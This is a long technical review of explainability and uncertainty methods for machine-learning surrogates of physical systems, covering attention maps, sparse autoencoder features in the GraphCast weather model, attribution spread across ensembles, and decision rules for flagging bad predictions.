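In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then combined the results with an attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

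Jain and Wallace found that attention did not consistently agree with gradients. Average rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks, and from 0.48 to 0.84 in simpler networks that did not mix the words before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the network had put most weight on "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave the same result.

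Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlations but rejected the test with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, bypassing the part of the network that normally computes them, so no trained network had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

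They proposed four tests of their own. One replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights. On a news dataset, this lowered the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as the best value) only from 0.964 to 0.960. Learning the weights made little difference there, so the dataset could not settle the question.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention, then gave the resulting attention weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On film-review sentences, the simpler network scored 0.82 with the original weights and 0.59 with the alternative ones, so the original weights held useful information about which words mattered. On medical records of anaemia, it scored 0.93 with either set.

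Later work has established that the size of an attention weight does not show how much an input matters, although *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the wider argument as unresolved. The evidence includes the work on vector lengths and experiments that remove whole heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes heads that put large weights on neighbouring words but were among the least important to the network. It also describes heads with smaller weights on rare words that were essential for unusual inputs.

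*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a more discouraging result for detecting bad predictions from attention maps. The paper tested a language model told not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, its average attention to the word in the instruction was almost the same when it obeyed (0.012) as when it failed (0.011).

These experiments used language models, and physical surrogates may behave differently. But the surrogates use the same formula, so it leaves out the same things. To learn whether a surrogate relies on an input, a user has to change something, such as the input or the weights, and see whether the prediction changes.

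### Attention on simulated cosmic rays

*What exactly did the Transformer learn from our physics data?* (Erdmann, Langner and colleagues, 2025) examines two transformers trained on simulations of cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei that reach the Earth at extremely high energies. These networks infer hidden properties from measurements rather than imitating a simulation, but the simulations provide known answers for judging the attention maps.

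One network received signals from a hexagonal array of ground sensors. Its design included no information about the layout, but it learned a list of 130 numbers for each sensor, called a positional encoding. After training, the encodings of the six sensors around the most strongly hit one were about equally similar to that sensor's encoding. This matches the near-symmetry of the particle showers that cosmic rays cause in the atmosphere. The encodings alone do not guarantee that the predictions respect this symmetry, but one could test that by rotating the signals by 60 degrees.

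Erdmann and colleagues trained the other network to pick out cosmic rays that came from galaxies in a catalogue. They used about a million simulated skies, each with around 4,000 cosmic rays, of which 10% came from those galaxies and the rest were background. Our galaxy's magnetic field bent the rays' paths differently in each simulation.

To draw attention maps, the researchers added up the weights that each particle received from all the others and averaged the results over 1,000 skies. Each of the eight heads concentrated on a different region of the sky. The brightest spots lay slightly to one side of the galaxies, as expected if the magnetic field deflects the particles. The researchers then compared the total attention on the galaxy particles with that on an equal number of background particles. The two totals were clearly separate in the three heads they show.

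This is good evidence that the weights are related to the task, but weaker evidence of physical reasoning. The galaxies were in the same places in every simulation, so a head that favoured a fixed region of the sky could produce similar maps and separate the two groups. Erdmann and colleagues note that the network would look for the same kinds of particles in a sky where they arrive evenly from all directions. They did not test how altering the attention affected the result, but they did apply integrated gradients, which indicated that the direction of arrival mattered most, followed by energy.

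### Using attention to hide inputs

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) presents SHAPformer, a transformer that forecasts time series and uses attention to explain its forecasts without interpreting the attention weights. The explanations are SHAP contributions, which require predictions from many subsets of the inputs. SHAPformer hides an input by setting its attention score to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. In the three-patch example, hiding A would leave weights of 0.73 on B and 0.27 on C.

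An ordinary transformer might give erratic predictions when inputs are missing, so SHAPformer's training hid each group of inputs with a 50% chance. The model can then predict from any subset of the groups without filling the gaps with values from other cases, which could create impossible combinations.

Hertel and colleagues tested SHAPformer on German electricity demand, electricity prices and an artificial series. The demand data had 13 groups of inputs, and SHAPformer evaluated all 8,192 subsets of these groups in 0.6 seconds. A standard approximation of SHAP took about eight minutes for an ordinary transformer. SHAPformer's forecast error was about 1% higher than the ordinary transformer's for demand and 8% lower for prices.

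In the artificial series, the researchers knew how each input affected the outcome. SHAPformer's estimates of each input's share of total importance were off by an average of 1.64 percentage points, compared with 5.41 for the next-best method. The comparison is imperfect because the other SHAP methods explained a different network, which may have learned different relationships. SHAPformer also underestimated the effect of the month, and its importance estimates varied by one to two percentage points between training runs.

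The method has a drawback for physical surrogates that these tests did not measure. When two inputs are correlated, SHAPformer learns to predict from either one and divides the contribution between them. If the inputs were sea temperature and carbon dioxide, training would reward the model for using carbon dioxide whenever the temperature is hidden. The explanation may then be faithful to a model that has learned to use carbon dioxide as a proxy for sea temperature, which a climate scientist wants to avoid.

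### Training a network to have a physical heatmap

Some researchers train a network so that its explanation matches the physics. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026) trained networks this way to locate the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measured displacements of the sheet's surface. They call their method attention-guided training. The "attention" is a heatmap from Grad-CAM++, which uses gradients to combine a network's internal maps. The networks are convolutional and have no attention weights.

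An ordinary network's heatmap highlighted the path of the crack, where the measurements contain artefacts. Fracture mechanics provides a formula for the stress field around the tip, which extends into the undamaged metal ahead of it. Talies and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (1 − cosine similarity of heatmap and target)

The researchers set λ to 2 and compared four targets. Two came from the theoretical stress field, one with a sharp cutoff and one that faded gradually. The other two were deliberately misleading and drew the heatmap to the corners of the image. They trained ten networks for each target, plus ten with no target.

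The table shows the averages. The validation loss measures errors on familiar data. Reliability is the share of predictions with exactly one connected patch for the crack tip, measured on 102 samples from an experiment with a different geometry and load. The deletion score measures faithfulness by removing highlighted inputs and tracking how fast the prediction deteriorates.

| Target for the heatmap | Validation loss (lower is better) | Reliability on unfamiliar data (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
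|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, sharp cutoff | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Stress field, gradual | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Both physical targets improved accuracy on familiar data and made the heatmaps more faithful. On unfamiliar data, one gave the best result and the other, the gradual target, gave the worst, although both came from the same stress field. The gradual target's results varied widely among its ten networks (standard deviation 0.28), so its last place is uncertain, but there is no sign that it helped. An engineer who chose a network for its faithful, physical-looking heatmap could have picked one that generalised worse than a network with no guidance.

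The misleading targets did surprisingly little harm on familiar data. Talies and colleagues think this is because those targets, like the physical ones, steered the networks away from the artefacts along the crack. If so, part of the benefit of the physical targets may come from avoiding bad data rather than from using the stress field.

The reliability score is a loose measure, because a single patch in the wrong place counts as a success. The researchers couldn't check the positions on the unfamiliar data because they had no labels for it. After training on the heatmap, a good match with the stress field is also no longer independent evidence about the network.

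### Sparse autoencoders

GraphCast passes messages between 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe and has no attention weights to plot. At each point it stores 512 numbers that change from layer to layer. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because it may respond to many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list v as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

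v ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼ wⱼ, with at most k of the zⱼ different from zero

Each dictionary entry wⱼ is a feature, zⱼ is its activation and b is a constant. Training needs no labels because it only minimizes the error in reproducing v. Researchers name the features afterwards by examining where and when they are active. A name such as "cyclone feature" therefore initially describes only a correlation between the feature's activity and cyclones.

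In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained autoencoders on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 layers, using four decades of weather data. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features, of which 32 could be active at any point. Some features followed the tropical rain belt, the morning heating of dry land, or atmospheric rivers. Two followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other data but stress that they have shown only a correlation.

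They also trained an autoencoder on an untrained version of GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and seasonal cycles too, because the input weather data have those cycles. Seasonal cycles are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything. The untrained network's features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's features followed weather patterns much more closely.

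The most convincing match was with tropical cyclones. Fewer than one mesh point in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone, yet one feature identified these points with an F1 score of 0.48. The best of the 512 individual numbers scored only 0.01.

### Changing a feature during the forecast

To test whether GraphCast uses the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its activation by a constant at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida in 2021. The storm strengthened when they increased the activation and weakened when they reduced it. With moderate changes, the storm kept roughly to its path and weakened over land. Its winds and pressures stayed close to gradient-wind balance, and checks on mass and vertical balance also gave reasonable results. Increasing the activation by half made the storm grow out of control and become unphysical.

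This shows that the feature affects the forecast, which no attention map or correlation can show. The feature may still not represent a cyclone in the physical sense, because GraphCast learned from weather in which wind and pressure nearly balance, and its later layers may restore that balance after a disturbance. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge this possibility but do not resolve it.

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same autoencoder to examine two processes that drive cyclones. They picked one feature associated with convection and one with rotation near the ground, then reset each to its usual level on storm-free days. Across seven rapidly strengthening storms, resetting the convection feature reduced the predicted fall in pressure by a median of 2.5 hectopascals, and resetting the rotation feature reduced it by 3.0. Resetting unrelated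 features reduced it by less than 0.1, but these features are a weak control. Inside the storms they were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so resetting them changed little.

Amplifying the features deepened most of the storms, which GraphCast tends to make too weak. Amplifying the convection feature by the best amount for each storm reduced the pressure error by a median of 51%. But a forecaster would not know the best amount in advance. When Gu and Last chose the amount for each storm using the other six, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, higher than the unmodified forecast's 6.4.

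The rotation feature did better under the same rule, with an error of 2.5 hectopascals. A simple statistical correction of the pressure that used nothing from inside the network had an error of 2.3 hectopascals. All these errors are relative to ERA5, whose central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hectopascals too high.

### A useful feature with no physical meaning

Gu and Last found six features in GraphCast that are tied to its mesh. When they rotated the weather around the globe by angles between 45 and 270 degrees, these features stayed at the same mesh points instead of moving with the weather. Removing one of them raised the global error in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface by 19% after two days, averaged over six starting dates. Removing another feature with a fixed pattern and similar coverage made almost no difference.

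The atmosphere has no mesh, so this feature cannot correspond to anything in it, but that does not necessarily make it a fault. Numerical solvers also have grids, and Gu and Last suggest that the feature might help move information between regions, though their one preliminary test of this found a negligible effect. This feature still shows that a list of physically recognisable features can leave out something the forecast depends on heavily.

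### Features that change with the autoencoder

The dictionary also depends on the training run that produced it. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on each of GraphCast's 16 layers, varying only the random starting values among the five. They compared the autoencoders' features with the location, strength and pressure pattern of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019.

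All five autoencoders for the eighth layer had a feature that followed cyclones, but the feature differed between autoencoders, and the median F1 score of each autoencoder's best one ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Each autoencoder also spread information about a cyclone over several features. In one autoencoder, the feature that best matched the storms' location was not the one that best matched their pressure pattern. A user who monitored "the cyclone feature" would therefore get results that depend partly on the autoencoder.

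A broader pattern was stable. In the earlier layers, the leading feature best matched the cyclone's current position. From the eighth layer on, it better matched the position six hours later, the time GraphCast is predicting. This is consistent with GraphCast calculating the storm's movement gradually. However, Liu and colleagues did not change any features, and they state that their results do not establish whether GraphCast uses them.

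Cyclones are a favourable case because they are compact and meteorologists agree on how to recognise them. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, had less success with Walrus, a general model trained on many kinds of fluid and material behaviour. They applied a sparse autoencoder to one layer and obtained more than 20,000 features, too many to inspect by hand. To narrow them down, they used enstrophy, a measure of how much rotation a flow contains.

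Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. Some groups of features intermittently played similar roles across simulations with different settings, but they did not clearly match the components into which physicists usually divide such a flow. Walrus also predicted some structures that were visibly too spread out or too concentrated, and the researchers linked some of these errors to changes in which features were active. Such a link could help detect bad predictions even if nobody can interpret the features, but it would first have to hold on flows that were not used to find it.

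## Combining explanation and uncertainty into one decision

A user who has checked a prediction in several ways still has to decide whether to accept it. Checks of bounds, budgets and physics residuals come first because they take little computation and can reject a prediction outright. If the prediction passes, the user then considers its uncertainty estimate and explanation, one of which may look fine while the other does not.

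Researchers have combined uncertainty and explanation in four ways. Some show both to an expert, while others measure how much the explanation varies across an ensemble, trace the uncertainty to the inputs that cause it, or treat an unusual explanation as a warning in itself. Much of this work comes from outside physics. According to Palar and colleagues, surrogate modelling and explainable AI have largely developed separately.

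### Showing both to an expert

The simplest way to combine attributions with uncertainty is to plot both next to the prediction, which requires no new method. The user computes an uncertainty for every output and an attribution for the outputs of interest. An expert then looks for places where the uncertainty is high or the attribution contradicts known physics.

This works only if the expert notices the problem. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested whether attribution maps helped people understand image classifiers. The maps helped people detect a bias and learn a classifier strategy that was new to them. But none of the attribution methods helped people understand the classifier's failures, which matter most when deciding whether to trust a prediction. A physicist looking at a weather map may do better, because they can use the equations to work out more about what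 the attribution should look like.

### A Bayesian network for ocean regimes

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues (2022), is an early study that combined explanations and uncertainty on a physical problem. They trained a Bayesian network to assign each point of the ocean to one of six regimes, labelled A to F. Each regime is a region where the same simplified version of the equations describes the currents. Earlier work had found the regimes by clustering the terms of those equations in an ocean simulation, so Clare and colleagues knew how important each input should be in each regime. They used this as their physical reference, although it only distinguished high, medium and low importance.

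The network had eight inputs: the ocean's depth, the sea level, the slopes of both in two directions, the effect of the Earth's rotation, and the wind stress curl, which measures how strongly the wind sets the water rotating. Clare and colleagues trained it on every ocean except the Atlantic and tested it on the Atlantic. It was right at 80% of points, about the same as an ordinary network.

They measured its uncertainty by the entropy of the six predicted probabilities:

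H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

If the network gives one regime 95% probability and the other five 1% each, the entropy is 0.28. An even split gives 0.69 between two regimes and 1.79 among all six. The entropy was mostly low for correct predictions and higher for incorrect ones. Most errors occurred in regime A, which is less clearly defined than the others.

Entropy did not reveal every error. Off the north coast of South America, the network assigned almost all the probability to the wrong regime, so its entropy there must have been low.

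To explain the predictions, Clare and colleagues drew a set of ordinary networks from the Bayesian one and applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and SHAP to each. Their maps show an attribution only where its 25th and 75th percentiles across the set have the same sign. Many of the attributions matched theory. For example, according to both methods, the wind stress curl strongly helped the network recognise a large wind-driven gyre (a circulating current).

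LRP assigned almost no relevance to the slope of the seabed, though the slope should matter in several regimes. In regime A, it assigned negative relevance to two inputs that should support the prediction. Regime A also had the highest entropy, so both the explanation and the uncertainty were warning signs there.

LRP and SHAP also disagreed with each other. The table gives the main examples, where "helpful" means that the input supported the prediction.

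| Regime and input | Importance in theory | LRP | SHAP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, east–west slope of sea level | High | Strongly unhelpful | Strongly helpful | High |
| B, ocean depth | High | Unhelpful | Helpful | Generally low |
| C, sea level | Medium | Irrelevant | Strongly helpful | Low |
| F, wind stress curl | Medium | Unhelpful | Strongly helpful | Low |
| F, north–south slope of sea level | Medium | Varied from unhelpful to helpful | Irrelevant | Low |

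Clare and colleagues summarised the LRP and SHAP trends for 42 pairs of regime and input. The trends matched for 25 pairs and had opposite signs for 6. The researchers concluded that the methods generally agree, and that the remaining differences reflect either how the methods work or high entropy in the predictions.

High entropy cannot account for the differences between LRP and SHAP in regimes B, C and F. In regime C, they probably differ because the network gives the wind stress curl so much weight that LRP assigns little relevance to anything else, whereas SHAP measures the effect of removing an input. This difference comes from the methods and does not indicate a bad prediction. The predictions for regime B were generally accurate, so flagging them because the methods disagreed would mostly have produced false alarms. Clare and colleagues did not test whether the explanations looked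 wrong off South America, where a warning would have been useful.

### Explanations that vary across an ensemble

Clare and colleagues took the idea of explaining many sampled networks from *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020). The user trains an ensemble, or samples networks from a Bayesian neural network, and applies the same attribution method with the same baseline to each network. The average attribution is the explanation, and the spread shows how much the importance of each input varies across the networks.

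The spread in explanations across an ensemble can reveal a shortcut even when the predictions agree. Suppose three climate emulators are trained on data in which sea temperature T and carbon dioxide C are always equal, and they learn to predict wT + (1 − w)C with w = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. When T and C are both 2, all three predict 2, so the ensemble's uncertainty is zero. But their sensitivities to temperature are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which shows that the data never determined which input matters.

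The check fails if all three emulators have converged to w = 0.2, because their predictions and explanations then agree. Only a comparison with the physical reference, w = 1, reveals the shortcut.

In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) generalise this approach to any attribution method and any way of sampling networks. They call the resulting set of attributions an explanation distribution and summarise it by its mean, variance, quantiles or agreement set. The agreement set contains the inputs whose attribution exceeds a threshold in at least a chosen share of the networks. With five networks and a required share of 80%, an input's attribution has to exceed the threshold in at least four.

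Some attribution methods use random sampling and give a slightly different answer each time, even for the same network. The variance of an attribution then has two parts:

total variance = variance between networks + average variance within a network

The user has to repeat the explanation several times on each network. Otherwise, sampling noise can be mistaken for disagreement between the networks.

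A few networks also give only a rough estimate of how much attributions vary. A formula in the same paper implies that the range from the lowest to the highest attribution among five networks will contain a sixth network's attribution only two-thirds of the time. Even a range that reliably contains the next network's attribution may not contain the physically correct one.

Chen, Yu and colleagues tested their framework on simulated faults in power-grid voltage, where they knew exactly when each fault occurred. Eight of the 15 fault types covered most of the signal, so almost any explanation located them. On the other seven, the average explanation from five networks overlapped the true fault better than a single network's (0.30 against 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match). The average explanation was better on five of these types and worse on two.

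The team did not report whether explanations vary more when the prediction is wrong, but they found that noise can change explanations a great deal. With the stronger of two noise levels, the correlation between the original and new average explanations fell to 0.11 on the seven harder types. Ordinary measurement noise could therefore trigger a flag based on changes in the explanation.

The choice of baseline affects the spread too. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) illustrates this with a linear model, where input i has the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) and x′ᵢ is the baseline value. If the weight wᵢ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the attribution has a standard deviation of 0.1 at a distance of 1 from the baseline and 0.5 at a distance of 5, even though the weight is equally uncertain in both cases. A fixed threshold on the spread would therefore flag inputs just for being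 far from the baseline.

### Comparing explanations across kinds of surrogate

Saves and colleagues include explanation checks in their workflow for building surrogates. For a hybrid-electric aircraft, they trained a surrogate on 300 simulations to predict fuel mass from 12 design variables. They retrained it on 100 random subsamples and recomputed each variable's importance to get 95% confidence intervals. These intervals help an engineer avoid reading meaning into an effect that depends on a few training cases, but they describe the surrogate as a whole rather than any single prediction.

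Their other check compares different kinds of surrogates. They trained 16 types, including Gaussian processes, random forests and neural networks, to imitate a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. They propose choosing surrogates by accuracy first, then keeping those whose explanations agree.

Surrogates that made similar predictions also tended to have similar explanations, and the two kinds of similarity had a correlation of about 0.85. Saves and colleagues take this as support for their filter. The correlation also suggests that comparing the predictions already provided much of the information in the explanations. They did not test whether disagreement between explanations identifies individual wrong predictions, and they acknowledge that the explanations mostly described the surrogates rather than the simulation.

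### Tracing uncertainty to its inputs

An attribution method can also explain the uncertainty estimate instead of the prediction. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) shows how to do this for the variance of a set of predictions. Suppose each network's attributions Rᵢ add up to its prediction. The variance of the predictions is then the sum of all the variances and covariances of the attributions:

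variance = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

With T = 3 and C = 1, the three climate emulators from earlier now predict 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8, which have a variance of 0.43. The contribution of temperature, 3w, has a variance of 0.96, and that of carbon dioxide, 1 − w, has a variance of 0.11. Their covariance is −0.32 and counts twice, so the total is 0.96 + 0.11 − 0.64 = 0.43. Most of the uncertainty comes from temperature, and the two contributions partly cancel.

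When T and C are both 2, each contribution has a variance of 0.43 and their covariance is −0.43, so the total variance is zero. A method that scores each input by summing its row of the covariance table would also return zero for both, so only the full table shows that the emulators disagree.

Other methods attribute different measures of uncertainty. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) lists Shapley methods that explain prediction errors, the width of a conformal interval, or variance. It adds a method that handles several related outputs and also attributes the dependence between them. This could help with a quantity such as drag, whose uncertainty depends on whether the errors at neighbouring points are related.

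*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) warns that the standard forms of SHAP and integrated gradients adapt poorly to measures of uncertainty. Saves and colleagues had a related problem when they applied SHAP to the predicted standard deviation of their aircraft surrogate. SHAP values are relative to an average, and the resulting plot wrongly made uncertainty appear to rise steadily away from the middle of the design range.

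Plots of the average uncertainty against each variable were clearer. For the influential variables, uncertainty peaked mainly at the edges of the range. Five of the 17 possible electrical layouts also had notably higher uncertainty. The team attributed this to a lack of training examples and recommended these layouts for new simulations. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) suggests the same use, as well as identifying which input has changed when new data no longer resemble the training data.

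Tracing uncertainty cannot catch a confident error, because there is little uncertainty to trace. It is more useful for deciding which simulations to run next.

### Unusual attributions as a warning

A user can also compare a prediction's attribution with those of earlier predictions. For example, the user could store the attributions of 1,000 predictions that a solver has confirmed, measure how far each is from their average, and flag any new prediction whose attribution is further from that average than 99% of them.

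*GAIA* (2023) applies this idea to image classifiers, using the gradients from which an attribution is computed. It treats abnormal averages or unusually few zeros in these gradients as signs that an input is out-of-distribution.

The size of an explanation can also help identify incorrect classifications. A formal explanation is a set of inputs that, when held fixed, guarantees the classification won't change however the other inputs vary within set limits. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) measured the size of this set for correctly and incorrectly classified images, 500 of each from two datasets. Size was competitive with the classifier's confidence at telling the two groups apart. The guarantee makes these explanations hard to compute for large networks.

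Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, attribute an output to trusted examples instead of to inputs. They make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how the loss changes on the new case and on a set of trusted examples. If the network handles the new case the same way as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that the network produced its output in an unusual way.

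Keenan and colleagues calculate the loss for a new case as if the network's own answer were correct, because the correct answer is unknown. They tested the method mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data. On image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method. They describe their evidence on out-of-distribution inputs as preliminary.

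The method would need to be modified for a surrogate trained on squared error, because the squared difference between the network's prediction and itself is zero, and small changes to the weights barely alter it. Tracking the predicted value instead of the loss might work.

All these methods compare a prediction with the model's usual behaviour, not with physics. If a climate emulator always uses carbon dioxide as a proxy for sea temperature, all its predictions have the same kind of attribution, including the trusted ones, so none of them looks unusual.

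### A decision rule for the four cases

A decision rule requires the user to define when uncertainty is high and when an explanation disagrees. The user can set the uncertainty threshold using predictions already compared with the solver. An explanation disagrees if it conflicts with a physical reference or firm physical knowledge. Wide variation across an ensemble, or an attribution unlike those of confirmed predictions, can also count as disagreement, but is weaker evidence.

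| | Explanation agrees | Explanation disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | Accept | Investigate |
| High uncertainty | Recompute with the solver | Collect data |

Parts of this rule have precedents. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) defines a model that withholds its prediction when its explanation's quality score falls below a threshold. *Selective Explanations* (2024) uses a fast network to produce explanations and corrects the uncertain ones with a slower, more accurate method. No one appears to have tested the complete rule on a physical surrogate.

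If uncertainty is low and the explanation agrees with the physical reference, the user accepts the prediction. The prediction can still be wrong, because the members of an ensemble can share an error and a comparison with a rough reference can miss a faulty dependence.

If uncertainty is high and the explanation agrees, the surrogate seems to use the right inputs but cannot determine the value precisely. Running the solver once gives an answer for that case. Solvers usually find a steady flow by repeatedly correcting a guess, so starting from the surrogate's prediction may shorten the run. If the uncertainty comes from measurement noise, running the solver will not remove it, and the user should report the range instead.

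If uncertainty is high and the explanation disagrees, the surrogate probably lacks suitable training data for this kind of input. A solver run would fix this prediction but not similar ones. The user should therefore run several new simulations, varying the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty, and retrain the surrogate.

Low uncertainty with a disagreeing explanation is the case that justifies combining the two signals, because a user who looked only at uncertainty would accept the prediction. Suppose a climate emulator makes a confident prediction, but its attribution gives all the credit to carbon dioxide and none to sea temperature. The user can investigate in three steps:

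1. Change the carbon dioxide alone and run the emulator again. If the prediction doesn't change as the attribution implies, the explanation is unfaithful and the alarm may be false.
2. Run the solver on the original input to find out whether the prediction is accurate.
3. Run the solver with the same change in carbon dioxide and compare its response with the emulator's.

The third step matters even if the prediction is accurate, because a model can get the right answer through a shortcut. If the responses differ, the user should restrict the emulator to cases where temperature and carbon dioxide change together, or retrain it on simulations that vary them separately. If the responses match, the physical reference may be wrong, and the user can accept the prediction.

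### An illustrative calculation

The benefit of a second flag depends on whether it catches errors that the first one misses. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 predictions are impossible but pass simple checks of bounds and budgets. An uncertainty flag catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 predictions. An explanation flag catches 50% and wrongly flags 10%.

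If the two flags are independent, the explanation flag catches half of the 40 impossible predictions that the uncertainty flag missed, so rejecting a prediction when either flag goes off catches 80 in total. But if the same predictions tend to trigger both flags, the explanation flag might catch only 8 of those 40, for a total of 68.

The last column of the table gives the average time per prediction if the user recomputes every flagged case. It uses the times from the aerofoil study, 3.8 seconds for the surrogate and about 25 minutes for the solver, and leaves out the time to compute the flags.

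| Rule for rejecting a prediction | Impossible predictions caught | False alarms | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty flag only | 60 | 495 | 87 seconds |
| Explanation flag only | 50 | 990 | 160 seconds |
| Either flag, independent | 80 | about 1,436 | 231 seconds |
| Both flags, independent | 30 | about 50 | 16 seconds |
| Either flag, overlapping | 68 | about 1,436 | 229 seconds |

The surrogate alone is almost 400 times as fast as the solver. Rejecting predictions that have the uncertainty flag reduces this to about 17 times, and rejecting those that have either flag reduces it to about 6.5 times. Rejecting only those that have both flags keeps it at about 95 times but misses 70 of the 100 impossible predictions.

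Adding the explanation flag to the uncertainty flag creates about 940 more false alarms, or 47 for each additional impossible prediction caught if the flags are independent and 118 if they overlap.

Under the decision rule, the user should investigate these extra cases, which have low uncertainty and a disagreeing explanation. If the flags are independent, about 2% of these cases are impossible, twice the share among all 10,000 predictions. If the flags overlap, 0.8% are impossible, which is below the overall share. Investigating every such case would be a poor use of the solver, and the user might do better to examine a sample and look for a common cause.

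The user could also catch more errors by lowering the uncertainty flag's threshold. If a lower threshold caught 80 impossible predictions with fewer than 1,436 false alarms, the explanation flag would be unnecessary. A fair test therefore has to compare the combined flags against the uncertainty flag alone at the same false alarm rate.

### Evidence that explanations add detection power

No published study appears to have measured whether explanations catch errors in a physical surrogate that both uncertainty estimates and physics residuals miss. The closest test comes from medicine. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both networks on other X-rays from that hospital and on X-rays from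 another American hospital and two in Vietnam, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network.

Researchers scored each explanation by how strongly the attribution was concentrated on the chest. They also measured the network's confidence by how far its output was from the decision threshold and how much that output changed when they altered the image slightly. A statistical model, fitted at the original hospital, combined these measures to predict which decisions were wrong.

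At the original hospital, the explanation score was almost useless for recognising when a network had wrongly reported a disease. The probability that a correct report had a higher score than a wrong one was 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer, where 0.5 is chance. The distance from the threshold did better, at 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the explanation score to the confidence measures changed the combined detector's result by between −0.023 and +0.005, depending on the network and hospital. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than about 0.011.

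The worst result was for the convolutional network in Vietnam. At the original hospital, reports with more concentrated attributions were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, so the statistical model treated concentration as a sign of error. In Vietnam, reports with concentrated attributions were more often right. Refitting the model with correct answers from Vietnam reversed the sign of the weight on concentration, but the improvement was still too small to distinguish from zero.

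For these reports, the explanation score was almost independent of the distance from the threshold, with correlations of at most 0.15 in absolute value. Independent flags combined well in the calculation with 10,000 predictions, where each flag was informative on its own, but a score that is unrelated to confidence can also be unrelated to errors.

Explanations did help somewhat with diseases that the networks had missed. After refitting at the new hospitals, they improved detection by 0.02 to 0.05 in three of the four combinations of network and location. Refitting required correct diagnoses from each new location, much as a surrogate's user would need solver runs for each new kind of input.

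A physical surrogate could give better results, because concentration on the chest is only a crude test of plausibility. A network can base its prediction on the lungs and still be wrong, whereas an adjoint model gives the expected size and sign of the response to every input. But a more exact reference does not guarantee a better flag. In Higgs and colleagues' Lorenz experiment, a flag based on distance from the physical reference would have been raised most often where the forecasts were best.

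## Where these checks fail as safeguards

An engineer who uses a flag to choose which cases to recompute can tolerate some missed errors, but a weather service or aircraft maker that relies on it to keep wrong predictions out of use needs to know how the flag fails. Most of the problems come from explanations, which can misdescribe the surrogate or mislead the expert who reads them.

### Explanations of untrained networks

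In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing an explanation's faithfulness by scrambling the network's weights and computing the explanation again. Scrambling destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation that hardly changes cannot have depended on it. In another version, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a large network can memorise even though the labels are unrelated to the images' content.

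Scrambling the weights of image classifiers changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM a lot, so both methods passed the check. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its map stayed almost the same however many layers were scrambled.

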